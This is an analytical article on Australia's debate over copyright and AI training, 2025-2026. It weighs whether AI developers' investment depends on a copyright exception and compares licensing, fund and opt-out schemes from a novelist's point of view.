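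Anthropic has proposed a way to deal with owners it cannot find. *ABC and SBS want AI firms to pay for news* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company told the committee it accepted the government's refusal of an exception but wanted "a narrow form of conditional approval" for training, under which owners could keep AI companies out with a robots.txt file. This file lists which pages of a website automated programs may visit. The public broadcaster SBS objected that companies routinely ignore these files. They are also of little use to a novelist whose book has been posted on a pirate site. The proposal would not produce a licence, because it treats owners who have never heard of robots.txt as if they had agreed.

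It is therefore wrong to call licensing "impossible" for a song generator, but nearly right for a general-purpose model trained on the open web. Farquhar weakened his case by using recording artists as his example, because music is one of the easiest kinds of work to license in bulk.

### Running models and training them

Farquhar's warning that data centres would go elsewhere applies more to those that train AI models than to those that run them. A data centre that answers users' questions with a finished model does not need the books and songs the developer copied during training, so the copyright rule gives a company little reason to build it outside Australia. When a data centre trains a new model, the copying takes place on site. Training can also be done far from users, because nobody is waiting for a reply, which makes it easier to move to a country with cheaper power or a more permissive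 law.

In 2025 Farquhar claimed only that copyright law made developers reluctant to train AI in Australia, according to iStart's *Digital embassies and a data centre hub for SEA*. His remark in June 2026 was about data centres in general, and the evidence is against it. More than 150 already operate in Australia, according to Thomson Reuters' *On a collision course* (2026). Lucy Hayward of the Australian Society of Authors has pointed to Amazon's commitment in June 2025 to spend A$20 billion (about US$13 billion) on Australian data centres over five years. In December 2025, about six weeks after the government ruled out an exception, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding to use a A$7 billion campus that the local company NextDC planned in Sydney. The memorandum is not a binding order, but OpenAI was evidently willing to plan for Australian data centres under the present law. Tim Ayres,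 the industry minister, has said that "the question isn't whether data centres will be built" but on whose terms.

Ormston's evidence also concerns data centres in general. He quoted the Australian Financial Review's reporting that investment decisions are "primarily based on access to capital, energy, water and physical land", and noted that major AI investments had gone to India, Malaysia and Thailand, where he said copyright law was as strict as Australia's. That is doubtful for Malaysia, whose Copyright Act allows fair dealing for purposes "including" research and criticism, which makes its list of purposes open-ended, unlike Australia's. More importantly, Ormston did not say how much of the money was for training. Neither his examples nor Amazon's multibillion-dollar investment can refute a claim about training alone.

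On training, Farquhar has better support. In September 2026 Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the company could not build a training centre in Australia "if the copyright law is as it exists", according to Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026). Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty*, drawing on press reports of a Treasury briefing note, says Anthropic told the government that a proposed investment of US$15 billion (A$21.6 billion) in developing models and in infrastructure such as data centres was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". Clayton Utz's *Watts on the line* also calls copyright reform a "critical pre-condition" for bringing training to Australia.

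Ormston called the copyright argument "a negotiating position", and companies that want a law changed do have an incentive to say that their investment depends on it. But there is evidence of the legal risk beyond what the companies say. Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion over pirated books in the United States, where it could at least argue fair use. Australia does not have that defence, so few boards would approve training a model there while they could train it in the United States.

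The companies' demand for certainty is less convincing. The Australian Treasury (2026) noted that Anthropic described American law on training as settled when it was not, and counted 81 American lawsuits over AI and copyright by February 2026. Developers train in the United States anyway, so they seem to need a reasonable chance of winning in court rather than certainty. In November the songwriters' body, APRA AMCOS, responded to the demand with a statement titled *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*.

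Changing the law might still not bring much training to Australia. A government briefing released by the Department of Industry (2026) says the prospect of cost-effective renewable energy drew Anthropic to the country, which fits Ormston's account. It also says Anthropic was building its own data centres only in the United States, so building one in Australia would be a change. Mallesons (2026) compared conditions for AI investment across the region and rated Australia well for its stable legal system, available capital and renewable energy potential. It thought the country needed a workable licensing framework "and fast", which is a different remedy from the exception Farquhar asked for in 2025.

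Nobody outside the companies knows how much investment the present law is deterring. Anthropic's US$15 billion combines model development with data centres that could also run finished models, and no published breakdown separates them. If all of it depended on being able to train in Australia, the loss would be slightly larger than Amazon's entire five-year commitment. In October 2026, a year after the government ruled out the exception, Anthropic told Parliament that it planned to invest billions in Australia, including in large new data centres.

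## Why creators' groups reject payment without permission

On 26 October 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the free exception that Farquhar had asked for, but she did not promise that developers would always need permission. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she said the government would consider "a new paid collective licensing framework" as an alternative to today's voluntary licences. The government would also consider a small claims forum, where creators could pursue minor infringements without an expensive lawsuit.

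Creators' groups welcomed the decision. The Copyright Agency (2025) congratulated the government on resisting pressure from "multinational AI developers". Michael Miller of News Corp called the decision correct and hoped it would push AI companies to license Australian content, according to iTnews' *Government rules out AI training exemption in copyright laws*. The Tech Council said it would join the government's talks and hoped for a framework that gave certainty to both developers and creators. Farquhar appears to have said nothing in public about the paid schemes proposed since.

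In *ABC Radio Interview*, Sabra Lane twice asked Rowland whether authors could refuse any use of their books. Rowland replied that the Copyright Act had "avenues" for this but that there was "a lot of conjecture" about whether the Act was clear enough. Her answer was vaguer than the current law, which almost certainly requires permission for commercial training, and it did not rule out a scheme that would pay authors whether or not they agreed.

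Rowland's department then asked for submissions by 11 December on three licensing options, according to the law firm Thomson Geer. The government could keep voluntary licensing, create a statutory licence with set payments, or let collecting societies license works on behalf of creators who had never joined them.

### The creators' fund

In early July 2026 the Australian Financial Review reported a different offer. According to So's summary in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (2026), AI companies would pay into a fund for creators every year and invest tens of billions of dollars in data centres in return for the exception the government had ruled out. Anthropic was "said to be offering a pool of funds", according to AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026). No report appears to link Farquhar to the idea.

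The only published figures come from independent senator David Pocock. He alleged that ministers were considering a copyright carve-out in exchange for at least $50 billion of data centre investment and roughly $350 million a year for the fund, and called it "the ultimate dirty deal". Australasian Lawyer reported that ministers rejected his description as inaccurate.

If Pocock's figure is right, dividing the $350 million a year equally among the 95,700 creative businesses that the industry counts in Australia would give each about $3,700, a useful sum for an author who earns the average $18,200 from writing. But that calculation leaves out foreign owners, whose works would make up most of any training collection. Sharing the money with them would leave very little for each owner, while paying only Australians could breach Australia's trade agreement with the United States, which requires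 equal treatment of American owners.

The fund would pay creators for a use of their work that they had no chance to decline. Dean Ormston of APRA AMCOS called the payment "a receipt for a robbery". Josephine Johnston, chief executive of the Copyright Agency, objected that it would leave creators' rights "at the whim of future governments' priorities and the tech sector largesse".

Creators made the same complaint in ARIA's *Open letter*, which had more than 4,000 signatures in one published version. AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026) put the number above 7,000 on 2 July, when the novelist Anna Funder, the children's author Andy Griffiths and others took their case to Parliament House. The signatories demanded "the right to say yes or no" and said AI companies wanted to go "from asking permission to asking for gratitude". They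 also objected that a company could shut down the fund once it stopped being useful.

Parliament could meet that last objection by making the payments compulsory, though it would have to draft the law carefully. In 1989 it let people copy recordings at home and put a levy on blank tapes to compensate copyright owners. The High Court struck down the levy in 1993 because it was a tax, and the act imposing it also dealt with other matters. A well-drafted levy would avoid this problem, but creators still couldn't refuse to let their work be used.

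For some Indigenous recordings, the ability to refuse commercial use matters more than the price. Leah Flanagan, who runs APRA AMCOS's Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander programs, said that some material in AI datasets had never been available for commercial use "by anyone, on any terms". An annual payment would set a price for material that its custodians had chosen not to sell.

### From consent to "control"

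The prime minister seemed to side with the creators on 15 July. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) said that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control", including "control of the price and value of their work". He called anything less theft. Annabelle Herd of ARIA (2026) took this as support for commercial licensing, in which "the artist decides what their work is worth and who may use it".

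Albanese had said "control", whereas the open letter said "consent". An artist who can remove her work from a scheme has some control over it, even if nobody asked her before including it. Control of the price is harder to reconcile with a fund or a statutory licence, because somebody else sets the payment under both.

On 15 September, Pocock tabled confidential consultation documents titled "AI on Australian Terms", which listed "compensation" and "control" among their principles. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) described two options. Under the first, an AI company that had signed deals with enough rights companies could train on any Australian material whose owner had not protected it. Under the second, the AI company would sign deals with collecting societies and similar bodies, which could also grant access to the work of non-members in the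 same industry. Under both options, creators who objected would have to "digitally protect" their work.

Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called this "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". Her description fits the first option well. It is less fair to the second, which, unlike a free exception, would require developers to pay a collecting society. The government said it was still consulting and wanted creatives to have both control and compensation.

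By November, Australasian Lawyer was describing the government's two options as a central fund and a minimum number of agreements. The government had released no draft legislation, so its critics were responding to several overlapping ideas.

### What each scheme would mean for one novelist

Suppose a developer in Sydney wants to train a model on a novel whose author owns the licensing rights and has not joined a collecting society. The schemes differ mainly in what happens if the author does nothing.

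| Scheme | Who decides whether the developer may copy the novel | Who sets the price | What happens if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licence | The novelist | She and the developer | The developer must leave the novel out |
| Statutory licence | Parliament | The law, or a tribunal if the parties cannot agree | The developer may copy it anyway but must pay |
| Extended collective licensing | A collecting society, unless she withdraws the novel | The society and the developer | The developer must leave it out of later training |
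| Exception with an opt-out | The developer, unless she has opted out | Nobody, because the use is free | The developer must leave it out if she opted out in the required way |
| Licensing quota | The developer, once it has signed enough deals with other owners | Each owner who gets a deal negotiates; the others get nothing | The developer must leave it out only if she has protected it |
| Central fund | The government, by granting the exception | The government, possibly after bargaining with AI companies | The developer may copy it anyway, unless the law adds an opt-out |

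In principle, the voluntary licence gives the novelist the most power, including the right to refuse. But negotiating over one novel could cost the developer more than the novel is worth to it, so the developer may never contact her, and she would earn nothing.

Under a statutory licence, an AI developer could copy a novel without the author's permission. The developer would report the copying to a collecting society and pay a fee, and the society would try to find the author and pass on her share. Australian schools already copy books and broadcasts this way. But a photocopied chapter rarely replaces the author's other work, while a model trained on her novel might write competing ones. She would have to accept that competition along with the fee.

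Under extended collective licensing, a society representing many authors negotiates with an AI developer. If the society rejected the developer's offer, nobody's book would be used for training. If it accepted, the licence would also cover a novelist who had no vote on the terms. She could withdraw her novel if she heard about the licence in time. If she found out after training, she could keep it out of the next model but could not remove it from the one already trained.

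An opt-out without a licence would give her less, since she could mark the ebook her publisher sells as opted out, but not the pirated copies. The Business Council of Australia's *Submission to Attorney-General’s Department’s consultation on copyright and AI* favoured "maximum autonomy" for owners to make voluntary deals and to opt out of training. An opt-out gives autonomy to owners who know the rule and can use it, such as a newspaper with its own website and lawyers.

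The licensing quota could weaken a novelist's bargaining position. If the law required 50 deals, for example, a developer would have reason to negotiate until it reached that number, but it could choose the 50 cheapest owners who qualified. After that, it could use her novel for free unless she had protected it, so it would have little reason to make her an offer. The actual threshold might instead be based on the value or variety of the deals, which would reduce the problem, but she would still depend on the developer choosing her.

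### The case for licensing without asking everyone

The best argument for these schemes is that the present law does little for creators whom AI companies don't approach for licences. Most licensing deals so far have been with News Corp, HarperCollins, the big record labels and other large rights owners. A self-published novelist has no comparable catalogue to license and cannot afford to sue a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

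Screenrights, a collecting society for film and television, made this argument from within the creative industries. Screenrights (2025) told the government in a submission that reform was needed to "level up access to licensing", particularly for smaller owners, and supported extended collective licensing. Screenrights' *Extended Collective Licensing* called the model "a pragmatic and fair compromise" for uses that would otherwise be impractical to license. Screenrights has an interest in a system that gives it more works to license, but the problem it identified is real. It also signed the July open letter, so it evidently thinks a collective licence can be compatible with consent.

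Creators can pool their bargaining power without giving up the right to be asked first. The Copyright Agency's *Collective licensing for AI* describes licences that let a business's staff put licensed news content into AI tools, and a planned extension in mid-2026 to other works that members have authorised. These licences cover the use of existing tools, and the agency has yet to show that it can sell one to a company training a large model. But such a licence would let authors negotiate collectively while leaving out the work of anyone who didn't join.

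Extended collective licensing, which covers non-members, would be most useful where the owners are impossible to find. But it would be hard to use there too, because a society for authors can plausibly represent a novelist who never joined but not everyone who posts on the web. The quota would cover such posts by letting developers take them for free.

Both September options also raise a problem with foreign works. If they covered only Australian material, as Information Age's description suggests, a developer in Sydney would still need licences for every American novel in its collection, which is the difficulty Farquhar described at the June summit. If they also covered foreign works, a society in Sydney could license a Chicago author's book unless she opted out under Australian law.

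Academics have been looking for a middle way. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a blog series about European law, judged extended collective licensing "the most balanced compromise" but found serious limitations in every model it examined. A statutory licence would either risk breaching treaty limits on copyright exceptions or be too narrow to give developers much certainty. In Australia, UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) announced a framework in October that aims to improve creators' position "without turning back the clock on AI".

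### Opposition from overseas and at home

Foreign copyright owners strongly opposed having Australian rules cover their work. On 19 October the News/Media Alliance (2026) and more than 60 co-signatories, most of them from outside Australia, told Albanese that the proposals would amount to an exception "in all but name". They feared that Australia would become a place to "launder infringement worldwide", where developers could train on everyone's work in return for a small payment into a pool. They also said the proposals would clearly violate the Berne Convention and other treaties. That is hard to establish before anyone has seen a bill, and the answer could well differ between a quota that pays some owners nothing and a collective licence that any owner can leave.

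The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members include film, music and publishing organisations, wrote to Farquhar on 2 November. It argued that his proposals would reduce copyright from an exclusive right to "a mere entitlement", and that the market for voluntary licences would disappear as a result. The second claim is persuasive for a statutory licence, because few companies would pay a publisher more than the statutory price for the same permission, although they might still pay for clean files or early access.

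The coalition was less convincing when it called the schemes an answer to "a non-existent problem". Licensing the open web is difficult, and that may justify special rules for pages whose owners cannot be found, but it doesn't justify applying the same rules to a novel that names the author's agent.

Rod Sims, the former competition regulator, said Australia could become a "tax haven" for AI companies. He noted that supermarkets routinely deal with far more suppliers than AI companies seem willing to. He also suggested that foreign copyright owners might challenge the law under the constitution, which requires "just terms" when the Commonwealth acquires property. Such a challenge would probably be strongest against the quota, because owners without a deal would get no payment. Sims would prefer the government to make AI companies negotiate or leave the dispute to the courts. He led the work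 on Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, which he credits with making Google and Meta pay media companies $1 billion.

In November APRA AMCOS launched a public campaign called "Not theirs to take", a slogan that does not mention price. The campaign's supporters included the Australian Society of Authors, ARIA and The Guardian. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) reported that the campaign asked people to sign a petition and write to their member of parliament.

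### The committee's report and what follows it

Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its final report on 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. In recommendation 31, the committee backed finding a new way to compensate artists whose work is used to train AI. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reported that the Coalition supported a change, while the music industry still opposed any change. The Coalition may not support the September options, which Cash had attacked.

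APRA AMCOS nevertheless welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. Everyone from the prime minister to the songwriters now endorses "control", but they have not agreed on whether a developer must ask permission before copying. Bansal (2026) argued in *AI is learning from creators’ work* that neither the committee's support for payment nor a possible class action had yet resolved the hard question.

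Shine Lawyers is investigating that class action. Any claim would concern past copying, so a new licensing scheme would not resolve it unless Parliament also released companies from past liability. Creators have reason to watch for such a clause because, according to the Treasury briefing on Anthropic, the company wanted "certainty over their liability to rights holders". Signatories to the open letter also accused tech companies of asking creators to absorb their legal liability before the companies listed on the stock market. The small claims forum Rowland proposed in 2025 would make it cheaper to sue over copying in Australia, but would not by itself help an author whose novel a company copied in Virginia.

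The government aims to bring its AI standards legislation to Parliament in early 2027. Speaking about artists' ownership and control in July, Albanese promised that "our laws will spell that out, plain as day", but he did not say whether the same bill would include the copyright changes.
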